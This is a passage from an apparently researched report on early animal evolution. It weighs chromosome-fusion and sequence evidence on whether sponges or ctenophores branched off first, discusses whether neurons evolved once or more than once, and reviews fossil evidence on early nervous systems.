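- Fused: ABCDEVWXYZ
- After the stretch DEVW flips over: ABCWVEDXYZ
- After the stretch BCW flips over: AWCBVEDXYZ

Just after the fusion, a single break between E and V would restore the original pair. After two flips, which are common in evolution, no single break can do it. More flips will nearly always mix the genes further, because far more arrangements are mixed than separated. Five genes of one kind and five of another can be arranged along a chromosome in 252 ways, if genes of the same kind are treated as interchangeable, and only two of those arrangements fully separate the kinds. With twenty of each, about one arrangement in 69 billion does. Schultz and colleagues compare the process to mixing two fluids, which don't separate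 again on their own.

Suppose that two groups of genes lie on separate chromosomes in single-celled relatives of animals and in ctenophores, but are thoroughly mixed on one chromosome in sponges, jellyfish and scallops. The simplest explanation is that the two chromosomes fused and their genes mixed once, in an ancestor of all animals except ctenophores. If sponges had branched off first, either the same fusion and mixing would have had to happen twice, or the ctenophore lineage would have had to separate the mixed genes again.

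To look for such cases, Schultz and colleagues assembled chromosome-scale genomes for a ctenophore, two sponges and three single-celled relatives of animals: the choanoflagellate *Salpingoeca rosetta*, the amoeba *Capsaspora owczarzaki* and a more distant species. They identified 31 gene groups that date back at least to the last common ancestor of animals and survive in *Capsaspora*, *Salpingoeca* or both. They found seven fusions that sponges share with cnidarians and bilaterians but not with ctenophores. The genes are mixed in all three lineages in four of these fusions, and only in cnidarians and bilaterians in the other three. They found no fusions that ctenophores, cnidarians and bilaterians share but sponges lack.

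The team left one of the two new sponges, a glass sponge, out of the main analysis because its chromosomes were too rearranged to be much use. It kept recognisable traces of only 10 of the 29 large groups of genes found in other animals.

Sponges could have acquired any one of these fusions independently. In *Topological mixing and irreversibility in animal chromosome evolution*, Schultz, Blümel and colleagues (2026) compared 5,821 genomes and found that each of the 406 possible pairings of those 29 groups has occurred somewhere among animals. But if two lineages each underwent seven fusions drawn at random from the 406 possibilities, the chance that four or more would match is about one in a million. Real fusions may not be random, since some chromosomes could join more readily than others, but that many matches would still be a surprising coincidence. The assumption that all the gene groups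 are real is more open to doubt.

### Copley's challenge

Little remains of the original gene groups after more than 600 million years. Schultz and colleagues could match 2,474 genes between animals and their single-celled relatives, but only 291 of these belong to groups that they traced back to those relatives. Each group contains between 5 and 29 genes, so few that some of the groups may be due to chance.

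The team tested for this by shuffling the genes in all four species of each comparison and counting how often a group of a given size appeared. Groups of five were very rare, and groups of eight never appeared in ten million shuffles. In *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, Copley (2025) argues that this test made the groups look far more significant than they are. Animal chromosomes resemble one another because animals are related, and shuffling each species separately destroys that resemblance. The test therefore measures how often the same grouping would arise by chance in four unrelated genomes, but the relevant question is whether animal chromosomes match those of a single-celled species.

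Copley demonstrated the problem by copying the genome of a sea anemone, renaming the genes and chromosomes, and adding the copy to a comparison as a third species. The duplicate added no information, so it should not have affected significance. But when he shuffled all three genomes separately, large groups arose by chance much less often, which would make any real group seem more significant. When he shuffled only the most distant species, the duplicate made no difference.

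Copley then tested each group of animal chromosomes as a unit against the single-celled species. In one case, 27 of the 1,874 genes compared lie on a particular combination of ctenophore, sponge and jellyfish chromosomes. *Capsaspora* chromosome 3 carries 182 of the 1,874 genes, so chance alone would put about 2.6 of the 27 there. The actual number is 15, and the probability of getting that many by chance is about two in a billion. That group is clearly real, but others failed the test. A fusion counts as evidence only if both of the groups that joined are real, so only three of the seven fusions survive under Copley's preferred version of the test.

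| Fusion | Mixed in sponges? | Passes Copley's test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1a | No | Yes, with both *Capsaspora* and *Salpingoeca* |
| G | No | Yes, with both |
| N | Yes | Yes, with *Salpingoeca* only |
| C1, F, L | Yes | No |
| Ea | No | No |

This seriously weakens the argument, because its strength came from the four fusions with mixing, and only N remains. N is complicated by *Capsaspora*, where its two halves also share a chromosome. Schultz and colleagues attribute this to a separate fusion because the genes are not fully mixed. A1a and G never mixed much in sponges, so a break in the ctenophore lineage could have undone either fusion. In glass sponges, the two halves of A1a are mostly on separate chromosomes, so that fusion may already have been undone once.

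Copley also points out that, when given shuffled genomes, one of the 2023 analyses still sometimes placed ctenophores first but never sponges, suggesting that something other than gene position biases the result. He also doubts that the lack of fusions favouring sponges means much, because the test misses real groups if they are small enough. For example, two genes are adjacent in *Capsaspora*, sponges, jellyfish and bilaterians, and share a chromosome in a ctenophore. They have almost certainly been together since before animals evolved, yet neither his test nor the original one detects their group.

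Copley has shown that the chromosome evidence is much weaker than the original statistics implied, but this is not evidence that sponges branched off first. A group that fails a significance test may still be real, and all three surviving fusions still favour ctenophores.

Schultz stands by the study, according to Scientific American. His 2026 paper with Blümel again treats fusion with mixing as irreversible, and AlphaGalileo's *Roadmap of animal biodiversity*, a press release about that paper, says that such fusions have already revealed the sister group of all other animals. But Copley's main criticism was never about irreversibility, and a survey of living animals can't show whether a few genes are grouped together in an amoeba by chance. Spang and Pisani accept Copley's criticism in full. Their verdict isn't neutral, since Pisani has argued since at least 2015 that sponges branched off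 first, but the demonstration with the duplicated anemone is hard to fault.

### The Steenwyk and King retraction

A few weeks before Copley's paper came out, Steenwyk and King (2025) published *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*, which looked like the best support in years for sponges branching off first. They tried to get round the sensitivity to method by using only genes that gave the same answer in two kinds of analysis. One kind, concatenation, joins all the genes into one long alignment, and each gene's contribution to the likelihood shows which tree it favours. The other, coalescence, builds a separate tree for each gene and so allows for incomplete lineage sorting. They applied this filter to new data from 100 species and to ten published datasets. Of the 785 tests they ran, 490 significantly favoured sponges, 295 were inconclusive and none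 favoured ctenophores.

Dunn praised the paper's measured tone but could not make sense of the results, and began corresponding with Steenwyk and King. He, Zhou and colleagues set out their findings in *Response to Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*, a letter to *Science* with supporting files. They concentrated on one version of the new dataset, in which 82 genes had consistently favoured sponges and 6 had favoured ctenophores. When they built a tree from the 82 supposedly pro-sponge genes alone, using the original paper's software and model, ctenophores branched off first.

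Some of the genes could not have favoured either side. A gene can help locate the root only if it has been sequenced in at least one sponge, one ctenophore, one other animal and one outgroup. Of the 869 genes in the dataset, 56 lacked ctenophores, outgroups or both, and 45 of those were among the 82 counted as support for sponges branching first.

Dunn and colleagues traced this to the coalescence score, which was calculated by taking species four at a time and checking whether their grouping in the gene's tree matched each hypothesis. The reference tree for the sponge hypothesis kept sponges apart and merged ctenophores with the other animals, while the tree for the ctenophore hypothesis kept ctenophores apart and merged sponges with the others. Two sponges and two jellyfish would therefore often match the sponge hypothesis and could never match the other, simply because sponges are more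 closely related to each other than to jellyfish. Two ctenophores and two jellyfish created the opposite bias, but this didn't cancel the first because the dataset had 29 sponges and only 13 ctenophores, which makes more than five times as many pairs of sponges.

The concatenation score had a separate fault. Steenwyk and King drew up two partial trees, one for each hypothesis, with most of the branching left open. They should then have found the best complete tree consistent with each and compared the likelihoods of those two trees, but they gave the software the partial trees instead. The resulting differences for single genes ran into the hundreds and thousands, when most should have been below ten.

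With both faults corrected, 544 genes gave consistent answers, 370 for ctenophores and 174 for sponges. Steenwyk and King agreed that their results were unreliable and asked *Science* to withdraw the paper. Thorp (2026), the journal's editor-in-chief, announced this in *Retraction* on 5 February. King told Scientific American, "We definitely screwed up." She said she had not posted the paper as a preprint because she feared unfair criticism in such a bitter dispute, but she regretted this because others might have caught the errors earlier.

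The corrected count is less decisive than it looks, because Dunn and colleagues calculated it for only one version of the data and under C60, a model that supporters of the sponge-first hypothesis would expect to leave some long-branch attraction uncorrected. If every gene has a long ctenophore branch, the error pushes them all in the same direction, and a majority of 370 to 174 could result from that bias as easily as from the true branching order. Requiring two methods to agree doesn't help much if both are prone to the same error. The retraction removed a large body of apparent evidence that sponges branched first, but it didn't resolve the older argument about models.

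### Where opinion stands

Rokas told Scientific American that people's views tend to follow their training. Zoologists and developmental biologists are more likely to favour sponges, because they find the gradual build-up of complex traits persuasive. People trained in genomics more often favour ctenophores and more readily believe that lineages gain and lose complex traits repeatedly. Rokas places himself in the second group but won't call the question settled.

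Judgements published in 2026 vary in the same way. *Sponges or Ctenophores?* finds that traditional evidence tends to favour sponges, while evidence from rarer, less reversible events increasingly favours ctenophores. It calls the chromosome result highly robust and says that criticisms of the method have all been hypothetical, though the second claim is hard to reconcile with Copley's reanalysis. Spang and Pisani think the only certainty is that the debate is "far from closed". The ctenophore tree has become common outside the specialist literature. For example, Quanta Magazine's *Ctenophores Aren’t Just Beautiful. They’re Biological Wonders* (2026) begins with comb jellies splitting off from the rest of the animals and doesn't defend the claim.

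Ctenophores are somewhat more likely than sponges to have branched off first. Sequence analyses place them first under a broad range of models and outgroups, and the chromosome fusions that pass Copley's test all favour them. The main reason for doubt is still long-branch attraction, which would produce much of the same sequence evidence if sponges had branched first. It is much harder to see how long-branch attraction could produce a shared chromosome fusion, so even a few more secure fusions would be strong evidence.

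More genomes may provide that evidence. Schultz and colleagues predict that every sponge, placozoan, cnidarian and bilaterian genome will show the four fusions with mixing, unless some sponges turn out to have branched off earlier than others. Their main analysis used sponges from only one class, the demosponges, and they had no complete placozoan chromosomes, so new genomes could prove them wrong. Confirming the prediction would not fully answer Copley's objection, because the doubtful step is the match between animals and single-celled species. To test that match, researchers need chromosome-scale genomes from more of the single-celled relatives, preferably ones that have rearranged their chromosomes less than *Salpingoeca* has.

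## Did neurons evolve once or more than once?

Neurons evolved once if human and ctenophore neurons descend from the same ancestral cells, and more than once if ctenophores evolved theirs separately. *Independent origins of neurons and synapses* (Moroz and Kohn, 2016) points out that both views are compatible with either sponges or ctenophores having branched off first, so knowing the branching order would not settle how many times neurons evolved.

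The dispute is almost entirely about ctenophores. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) says that cnidarian and bilaterian neurons are almost certainly homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor, but that the status of ctenophore neurons is unclear.

### From consensus to dispute

For more than a century, most biologists assumed that neurons evolved once. They thought sponges preserved a stage before neurons, and cnidarians preserved the simple nerve net that came next. In the early 1970s, the neurobiologist Dmitry Sakharov asked why animals use so many different transmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between cells. He proposed that neurons with different transmitters descend from different kinds of secretory cell.

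Moroz revived this idea and applied it to ctenophores after his team sequenced the genome of *Pleurobrachia*. In the version he and Kohn defend, the common ancestor of all animals had no neurons or synapses, and sponges and placozoans never evolved them. Neurons then evolved in ctenophores and, separately, in the ancestors of cnidarians and bilaterians.

Joseph Ryan's team, which sequenced the other early ctenophore genome, concluded that the common ancestor had a simple nervous system and that sponges and placozoans lost it. Max Telford, a zoologist at University College London, also finds loss plausible for sponges, which sit still and filter water. "Simplification and loss happens all the time," he says in Scientific American's *Did Neurons Evolve Twice?*

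Jékely, Paps and Nielsen (2015) take a more conditional position in *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems*. They argue that ctenophore neurons share an ancestry with those of other animals, and they thought sponges had probably branched off first, which makes a single origin easy to accept. If ctenophores branched off first instead, they would expect the common ancestor to have had only a few types of "protoneuron". Sponges and placozoans would then have lost or reduced these cells, while ctenophores and the ancestors of cnidarians and bilaterians separately built complex nervous systems from them.

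Arendt told Scientific American that he was undecided. Recent papers still disagree. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) says that ctenophores probably evolved a nervous system independently, while *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* (2026) treats the question as open. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* (2026), a study of *Hydra*, places the first neurons in the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians, which would mean that ctenophores evolved theirs separately.

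### Missing transmitters and genes

Ctenophores, which swim by beating eight rows of cilia, have a fairly elaborate nervous system. One nerve net lies beneath the skin, and more neurons are scattered through the mesoglea, the jelly that fills the body. The tentacles contain nerve cords, and a sensory organ sits at the end opposite the mouth. Moroz and Kohn estimate that *Pleurobrachia bachei* has 5,000–7,000 neurons in its two nets. Another ctenophore, *Euplokamis*, has giant axons along its rows of cilia that trigger a fast escape. Ctenophore neurons do much the same job as neurons in other animals, so the case for independent origins rests on how they work.

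Moroz's team searched the *Pleurobrachia* genome, and the active genes of ten other ctenophore species, for the enzymes that make the classical transmitters, which are small molecules such as acetylcholine, serotonin and dopamine. The team found enzymes for only two, glutamate and GABA. A computer search can miss a gene that has changed a lot, so the researchers also looked for the molecules themselves, using a chemical method that detects minute traces. They found no acetylcholine, serotonin, dopamine, noradrenaline, octopamine or histamine. When they applied candidate transmitters to ctenophore muscle, glutamate made it contract, and the others did nothing even at high concentrations. They found GABA in muscles but not in neurons, so the team thinks it is probably a by-product of metabolism.

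Even the use of glutamate looks unusual. *Pleurobrachia* has 14 genes for one class of glutamate receptor, and they form their own branch on the receptors' family tree. It also has eight genes for the enzyme that makes glutamate from glutamine, whereas most animals have one and humans have two. All living cells contain glutamate, so Moroz and Kohn suggest that different lineages independently adopted it as a transmitter.

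Ctenophores also differ from other animals in the genes that direct cells to become neurons. Mohri and Watanabe (2024), in *Neuromuscular organization of the benthic ctenophore, Vallicula multiformis*, note that the first two ctenophore genomes sequenced lack genes that other animals with neurons generally have. Some familiar neuronal genes, such as those of the ELAV and Musashi families, are present but seem inactive in ctenophore neurons.

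This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Jékely and colleagues point out that two of the missing genes, *neurogenin* and *neuroD*, occur only in bilaterians, so cnidarians such as jellyfish lack them too. Nobody concludes from this that jellyfish evolved neurons separately from humans.

Most of the missing transmitters now have the same problem. In 2016 Moroz and Kohn thought that both cnidarians and bilaterians had adopted them. But Moroz (2023), in *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling*, describes acetylcholine and the monoamines, which include serotonin and dopamine, as bilaterian inventions, and cites a later survey of the enzymes in support. If he is right, the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians had neurons that didn't use these transmitters, and the even older ancestor they shared with ctenophores could have had such neurons too. The absence of serotonin in a ctenophore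 therefore can't show that its neurons had a separate origin.

Ctenophores may also have lost some transmitters, or the first surveys may have missed a few. Jékely and colleagues cite older drug experiments in which acetylcholine and adrenaline seemed to help control the light that some ctenophores produce. *Mnemiopsis* also has a gene for acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine. By 2023 Moroz's own list of ctenophore transmitters included glutamate, nitric oxide, several neuropeptides and "possibly some catecholamines", the group that includes dopamine and adrenaline.

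### Unfamiliar peptides

Ctenophores seem to rely heavily on neuropeptides. Software that looks for secreted peptides found 72 candidates in *Pleurobrachia* and 42 in *Mnemiopsis* under a strict threshold, and more than 350 in each under a looser one. These are predictions, but researchers have since located some of the peptides in the animals and shown that they affect behaviour. Almost none resembles a peptide from any other animal, though Moroz allows two possible exceptions.

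A separate origin would explain this, but so would a very long time apart. Only a few of a neuropeptide's amino acids usually stay the same between distant lineages, and a resemblance that slight is hard to tell from chance. Suppose two peptides count as relatives if they have the same amino acids at two particular positions. If all 20 amino acids are equally common, a random pair has a 1 in 20², or 1 in 400, chance of matching. Checking 72 ctenophore peptides against 50 from a jellyfish takes 3,600 comparisons, so about nine pairs would match by accident. A stricter test would remove the accidental matches, but it would also reject any true relatives that still share only two amino acids.

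Other animals pose the same problem as ctenophores. Jékely and colleagues report that cnidarians, placozoans and bilaterians share few recognisable neuropeptides, and that some flatworm neuropeptides have changed beyond recognition, even though flatworms are bilaterians and certainly inherited their neurons.

The history of ctenophores makes the comparison harder still. Living species have very similar copies of one widely studied gene, which suggests that their last common ancestor lived recently, perhaps only 66 million years ago. If the lineage is about 600 million years old, nearly nine-tenths of its history came before that ancestor, on what is called the stem. Any transmitter or peptide that changed on the stem would now look the same in every living ctenophore, so the change could be mistaken for an original feature. An older common ancestor would shorten the stem but still leave plenty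 of time for such changes. Neurons could also have evolved from scratch on the stem, so its length doesn't favour either a single origin or multiple origins.

Receptors may be more informative than peptides because they are much longer proteins, which makes their relationships easier to trace. Both ctenophore genomes contain nearly 30 genes for DEG/ENaC ion channels. In cnidarians and some bilaterians, neuropeptides open some of these channels directly, which allows peptide signals to act quickly. Jékely and colleagues suggest that if ctenophore channels respond to peptides in the same way, the common ancestor probably used fast peptide signalling too. However, placozoans also have DEG/ENaC channels, so this signalling could have begun before neurons.

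### A nerve net without internal synapses

In the late nineteenth century, Camillo Golgi thought the nervous system was one continuous network, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued that it consisted of separate cells. Electron microscopes settled the matter in Cajal's favour in the 1950s by revealing the gaps at synapses. But in at least one part of one young ctenophore, the neurons do form a continuous network, as Golgi thought.

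In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore* (2023), Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues froze *Mnemiopsis* hatchlings under high pressure to preserve their fine structures. They photographed the surface of a block of tissue with an electron microscope, shaved off a thin layer and photographed the new surface. By repeating this many times, they could trace cells in three dimensions. They reconstructed five neurons from the net beneath the skin, six from the mesoglea and 22 probable sensory cells.

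The branches of the five skin neurons were joined, with no membrane between them. The team found no chemical or electrical synapses inside this net, and smaller samples from two more animals gave the same result. The images did show electrical junctions in the comb rows, so the method could detect them. As another check, the team injected a dye that spreads through membranes into one cell of two-cell embryos. The dye later labelled only half of the body, except in the skin net, where it appeared in cells throughout the animal.

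Some sensory cells do have synapses onto the net, and the net has synapses onto cells that drive the comb rows. It is unclear how a signal crosses the net itself. The neurons have voltage-gated ion channels, so they may be able to fire. But their branches resemble strings of pearls, with sections only 50–60 nanometres wide between the swellings, and Moroz notes that such narrow sections would strongly resist an electrical current. The swellings contain vesicles, some of them filled with neuropeptide. Burkhardt and colleagues suggest that the whole net may work like a gland spread through the body, releasing peptide from many places at once. This would fit earlier measurements in which signals travelled more slowly in ctenophores than in the nerve nets of other animals.

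Burkhardt and colleagues conclude that the ctenophore net may resemble other nerve nets only superficially, but they leave open whether neurons evolved more than once. They also studied only very young animals, so adults might differ. Some popular accounts overstate the findings. For example, Scientific American describes much of the ctenophore nervous system as neurons without synapses, but only five of the 33 reconstructed cells were fused.

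Fused neurons are also weak evidence about ancestry. Moroz lists examples from at least six animal phyla. The best known is the squid, whose giant axons form when the extensions of many neurons merge, and nobody thinks squid evolved neurons independently of other animals. Moroz concludes that the fused ctenophore net is probably a later specialisation as well, yet he also counts it as further support for independent origins. These two claims seem inconsistent, because if the neurons fused long after they first evolved, their fusion is not evidence of which cells they came from.

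### Shared parts

Arguments from similarity have the opposite problem, since two lineages could have evolved neurons separately from the same inherited parts. Jékely and colleagues note that ctenophores have five proteins that form the core of the synaptic release site in other animals. They suggest that the common ancestor may therefore have had chemical synapses, but add that placozoans have at least two of the five proteins and no synapses. Sponges also have synaptic genes, and *Evolution of glial cells* (2024) reports that tissues in both sponges and placozoans contract in response to transmitters.

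The most useful similarities would be those that ctenophores share with cnidarians and bilaterians but not with animals that lack neurons. Jékely and colleagues' two main candidates are innexins, which form electrical synapses in many invertebrates, and opsins, light-sensitive proteins that in ctenophores probably work in sensory cells with cilia, as they do in some other animals. But innexins also function outside the nervous system, and Burkhardt and colleagues cite work that did not find any innexin gene active in the fused net. Opsins have a similar limitation, because animals can sense light without neurons. The larvae of several sponge species, for example, steer by light using a ring of pigmented cells that have no nerve connections.

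Moroz and Kohn propose a stricter test. They argue that a single origin requires genes or genetic switches that exist only in animals with neurons and that are active in ctenophore neurons or control their development. They compared the activity of more than 100 candidate genes and found none that marks neurons in every animal group. Many were active in ctenophore embryos before any neurons had formed.

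This shows that the known similarities are weak, but the test is biased against a single origin if ctenophores branched off first. If neurons also evolved only once, sponges and placozoans descend from animals with neurons and could have kept many of the old neuronal genes for other purposes. Those genes would fail the test because they also exist in animals without neurons, so a single origin could leave few or no genes that pass.

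The appearance of synapses also doesn't settle whether neurons evolved once. Ctenophore synapses look quite different from most others, with a layer of vesicles on the sending side, a flat sac of internal membrane above it and one or more mitochondria. In 1974 Horridge warned that even a close resemblance might mislead, because any device that passes a chemical across a narrow gap has to meet the same physical demands. Electrical synapses are a clear example of a misleading resemblance. Vertebrates mostly build them from connexins and insects from innexins, two unrelated families of proteins that form pores of much the same shape.

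Researchers might learn more from how the neurons develop. The gene *SoxB* is essential for forming neurons in the sea anemone *Nematostella*, and Jékely and colleagues suggest disabling the ctenophore version to see whether neurons still form. If they didn't, that would support a single origin. But placozoan peptide-secreting cells also share some developmental genes with neurons, so a convincing case would need a whole sequence of genes that produces neurons in ctenophores and cnidarians but does something else, or nothing, in sponges and placozoans.

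### Counting gains and losses

Another approach is to ask which view requires fewer evolutionary changes. Suppose for simplicity that placozoans split off before cnidarians and bilaterians separated, that the chance of a lineage evolving neurons is *p*, and that the chance of a lineage losing them is *q*. Ignoring everything else, the probabilities are as follows:

| First branch | Single origin | Independent origins | Single origin is likelier if |
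|---|---|---|---|
| Sponges | One gain, one loss: *pq* | Two gains: *p*² | *q* is greater than *p* |
| Ctenophores | One gain, two losses: *pq*² | Two gains: *p*² | *q*² is greater than *p* |

If all changes count equally, the two views require the same number of changes on the sponge-first tree, while independent origins require one fewer on the ctenophore-first tree. But gains and losses probably aren't equally likely. If ctenophores branched first and *p* is one in a thousand, a single origin is ten times more likely than independent origins when *q* is one in ten, but ten times less likely when *q* is one in a hundred. Nobody knows either probability nearly well enough to choose between these cases.

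If placozoans are the sister group of cnidarians, they must have lost their neurons under either view. A single origin would then be more likely on the ctenophore-first tree whenever *q* is greater than *p*, and always more likely on the sponge-first tree.

The best evidence on how easily animals lose neurons comes from myxozoans, tiny parasites with no trace of a nervous system. They are cnidarians, so their ancestors certainly had neurons. Telford cites them to show that animals can lose neurons completely. The only other example Jékely and colleagues mention is the rhizocephalans, parasitic relatives of barnacles. The adults have no nervous system, but their free-swimming larvae have a normal one.

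Both examples are parasites, and Moroz and Kohn stress that nobody has found such a loss in a free-living lineage. Moroz mentions that even orthonectids, which are also parasites, still have about two dozen neurons. Telford's argument that sponges don't need neurons applies better to adults than to larvae, many of which swim, and it doesn't apply to placozoans, which crawl to find food. If sponges and placozoans descend from animals with neurons, they lost a fast way of coordinating movement and had to rely on slower ones.

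These examples may still understate how easily the earliest animals could have lost neurons. A free-living animal today usually depends on a large nervous system that controls most of what it does. An early animal with a few simple neurons would have depended on them much less, and animals often lose individual cell types. Birds have lost the cells that make dentine in teeth, and sea slugs have lost the cells that secrete a shell. Jékely and colleagues therefore think it very improbable that sponges and placozoans both lost a complex nervous system, but find the loss of a few protoneurons believable.

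Moroz and Kohn object that a single origin requires a third loss, in which ctenophores lost most of the ancestral transmitters and neuronal genes. They see no reason why an active predator would lose them. The objection is weaker if many of those transmitters and genes first appeared in bilaterians, since ctenophores would never have had them.

If ctenophores branched first, the most plausible single origin seems to be an ancestor with a few protoneurons. This explains why ctenophore nervous systems differ so much from others without requiring sponges to have lost anything elaborate. It also makes the dispute partly about what counts as a neuron. Moroz agrees that the common ancestor had secretory cells that signalled to one another, and he has elsewhere described the first neurons as secretory cells without synapses. Jékely and colleagues' protoneurons could already communicate through a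 mixture of peptides, electrical signals and synapses. If they had even simple synapses, they would probably count as neurons for the evolution anchor, but if they only released peptides, the anchor would start later, and at different times in the two lineages.

### Different sources in the same animal

Some biologists think neurons had more than one source even within a single lineage. Arendt, for example, suggests that they came from both secretory cells and contractile tissue. Moroz, following Sakharov, goes further and predicts that every nervous system is a mixture of cell lineages with separate histories. He thinks neurons could have evolved from secretory cells in any of the embryo's main layers.

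Ctenophores may be an example. Their mesogleal neurons share features with muscle cells, but the neurons in their skin net do not. Burkhardt and colleagues also found that the two populations look different. The mesogleal neurons they reconstructed are separate, star-shaped cells and lack the dense vesicles found throughout the skin net.

Moroz suggests testing the idea by comparing gene activity in single cells. If new types of neuron arise when an older type splits in two, the similarities between types should form a branching tree. If unrelated cells became neurons by adopting the same sets of genes, the similarities should look more like a net. He expects to find both patterns. Neither would settle whether neurons had a single origin or independent origins, as those terms are usually used in this dispute, because the common ancestor of all animals could already have had neurons from several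 sources. In that case, the start date would be when the oldest of those neurons evolved.

News stories in September 2026 made a similar-sounding claim. *Textbook Rewrite* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that a study in *Nature Neuroscience* found two distinct origins for the human brain. Kyle Loh, whose Stanford laboratory hosted the work, said it suggests that "evolution took two existing neural systems and pushed them together spatially".

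The study is about brain regions, and an earlier version, *Two parallel lineage-committed progenitors contribute to the developing brain* (Dundes, Jokhai and colleagues, 2025), gives the details. The team labelled brain-forming cells in mouse embryos about a week after conception and later located their descendants. Of 494 clusters of descendants in 16 embryos, about 63% lay only in the forebrain or midbrain, 33% lay only in the hindbrain, and very few spanned both. The team then grew both kinds of precursor from human stem cells and exposed each to the signals that normally produce the other's part of the brain, but for the most part neither switched.

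Dundes and colleagues found similar pairs of cell populations in macaques, chickens, zebrafish and acorn worms, so the division may go back 550–600 million years to the common ancestor of these animals. That ancestor was a bilaterian, and its ancestors already had neurons. Two parts of an organ can also develop from separate cells without having evolved separately. The heart, for instance, forms from two groups of precursor cells. Cockerill notes that the evidence can't show whether the two parts of the brain evolved independently. The finding therefore has no bearing on when neurons first appeared or how many times they evolved.

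### From a tree to a branch

The two possible trees and the two views of neuron origins give four combinations. The table shows where the neurons of the human lineage arose in each, again assuming that placozoans split off before cnidarians and bilaterians separated and that lineages lost neurons only where the combination requires it.

| First branch | Single origin | Independent origins |
|---|---|---|
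| Sponges | After sponges split off, before ctenophores did. Placozoans later lost their neurons. | After placozoans split off, before cnidarians and bilaterians separated. |
| Ctenophores | On the animal stem, after the split from choanoflagellates and before ctenophores split off. Sponges and placozoans later lost their neurons. | After placozoans split off, before cnidarians and bilaterians separated. |

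The order in which sponges and ctenophores split off affects when neurons arose in the human lineage only if neurons evolved once. If placozoans are the sister group of cnidarians, both entries in the right-hand column move back one branch, to the period before placozoans, cnidarians and bilaterians began to separate.

The evolution anchor counts the computation of all animals, so if neurons evolved more than once, its count strictly begins with whichever came first. Those could be the ctenophores' neurons, which might have appeared at almost any time along their long stem lineage. But ctenophore neurons would have contributed nothing to the evolution of the human brain, so the human lineage gives a more sensible start date for estimating how much computation it took to produce human intelligence.

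Each entry in the table is a branch covering an interval of time, and neurons could have evolved at any point in that interval, even if researchers knew the exact dates of the splits at both ends. If sponges branched first, a single origin falls in the short interval between the first two splits among living animals. If ctenophores branched first, it falls on the animal stem, which could be far longer. All four intervals end by the time cnidarians and bilaterians separated, so the date of that split is the minimum age for neurons in the human lineage.

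## What do fossils say about the earliest nervous systems?

The oldest fossil cnidarian or bilaterian gives a minimum age for neurons in the human lineage, because the common ancestor of the two groups almost certainly had neurons. The fossil only has to show that the two groups had already separated. It doesn't have to preserve nervous tissue, which rots quickly and is known only from the Cambrian onwards. For the Ediacaran, palaeontologists have to work from body shapes, possible muscles and marks on the sea floor.

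### Nerves in Cambrian rocks

Fossils can preserve nervous tissue, though Budd (2015) recalls in *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems* that direct fossil evidence of nervous systems seemed fanciful until recently. *Unlocking the early fossil record of the arthropod central nervous system* (2015) points out that insects in amber still have recognisable brains. Much older nervous tissue survives in Cambrian deposits such as the Burgess Shale in British Columbia, where soft bodies left thin films of carbon in the rock.

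The oldest examples are worms from the Kuanchuanpu Formation in southern China, which Cosmos' *Fossil shows evolution of early nervous system* dates to 535 Ma. Each has a long, narrow structure along its belly. Queen Mary University of London's *New fossil discovery sheds light on the early evolution* reports that this structure closely resembles the nerve cord of living priapulids, or penis worms, and also appears in younger Cambrian worms. The fossils preserve impressions of the cords rather than the tissue, so the identification depends on shape and position. If that identification is right, neurons must be older than these worms, because a nerve cord is already centralised.

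Cambrian arthropod fossils preserve more detail. *Proclivity of nervous system preservation in Cambrian Burgess Shale-type deposits* (Ortega-Hernández, Lerosey-Aubril and Pates, 2019) describes specimens of *Alalcomenaeus* from two separate deposits in the western United States. They show complementary views of its nervous system, with a brain connected to four eyes and a cord running through the body. These specimens answer the sceptics' objection that many reported nervous systems are incomplete or come from a single exceptional specimen. *Brain anatomy of the Cambrian fossil Jianfengia multisegmentalis informs euarthropod phylogeny* (Strausfeld, Andrew and colleagues, 2025) describes another brain, from southern China, with features that suggest a link to crustaceans and insects. Arthropods therefore had several kinds of brain more than 500 million years ago.

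The best fossil nerves outside the bilaterians belong to a ctenophore. In *Cambrian comb jellies from Utah illuminate the early evolution* (2021), Parry, Lerosey-Aubril and colleagues describe a 14.5-millimetre specimen of *Ctenorhabdotus campanelliformis* that is about 500 million years old. They mapped its carbon with an electron microscope and found strands 19–40 micrometres thick beneath the comb rows, running from the sensory organ at one end to a thicker ring around the mouth. They interpret the strands as giant axons and the ring as a nerve ring. The edges of the fossil have no similar carbon line, which makes it less likely that the strands formed when the body was flattened. Still, this is the only known specimen of the species.

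Only one living ctenophore, *Euplokamis*, has comparable axons, and it lacks the ring. Harvard University's *Rare Cambrian fossils from Utah reveal unexpected anatomical complexity* reports the team's conclusion that ctenophores started with condensed nerves and most later lost them. This makes the nerve nets of living ctenophores a less reliable guide to the group's first nervous system. Some of the differences between ctenophores and other animals that supporters of independent origins emphasise could have arisen after the Cambrian.

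### From bodies and trails to neurons

No Ediacaran fossil shows a convincing nerve. The indirect evidence varies a lot in strength:

| Evidence | Support for neurons | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A cnidarian or bilaterian body | Strong | The fossil may belong to another group |
| Muscle fibres | Strong | The fibres may not be muscle |
| A trail or burrow | Moderate | Organisms without neurons can also leave trails |
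| Signs of grazing | Weak to moderate | Placozoans graze without neurons |

A fossil cnidarian or bilaterian is strong evidence that neurons had already evolved, even if the animal was on the stem of its group. A stem cnidarian, for example, lived after the split from bilaterians, and neurons evolved before that split. The argument fails only if the fossil belongs to neither group, or if cnidarians and bilaterians evolved their neurons separately, which few biologists now believe.

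Muscle is good evidence of neurons because free-living animals with muscles today also have neurons, while sponges and placozoans have neither. It isn't proof, because an early animal could have had muscle-like cells that passed signals directly to one another.

Trails are more ambiguous. Budd notes that single-celled foraminiferans explore surfaces and can leave fairly complex traces, and that placozoans and sponge larvae could do so too. Computer models can also reproduce complicated trails from very few rules. Budd still thinks bilaterians made the late Ediacaran trails, because they closely match trails that only bilaterians make today.

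### Possible cnidarians

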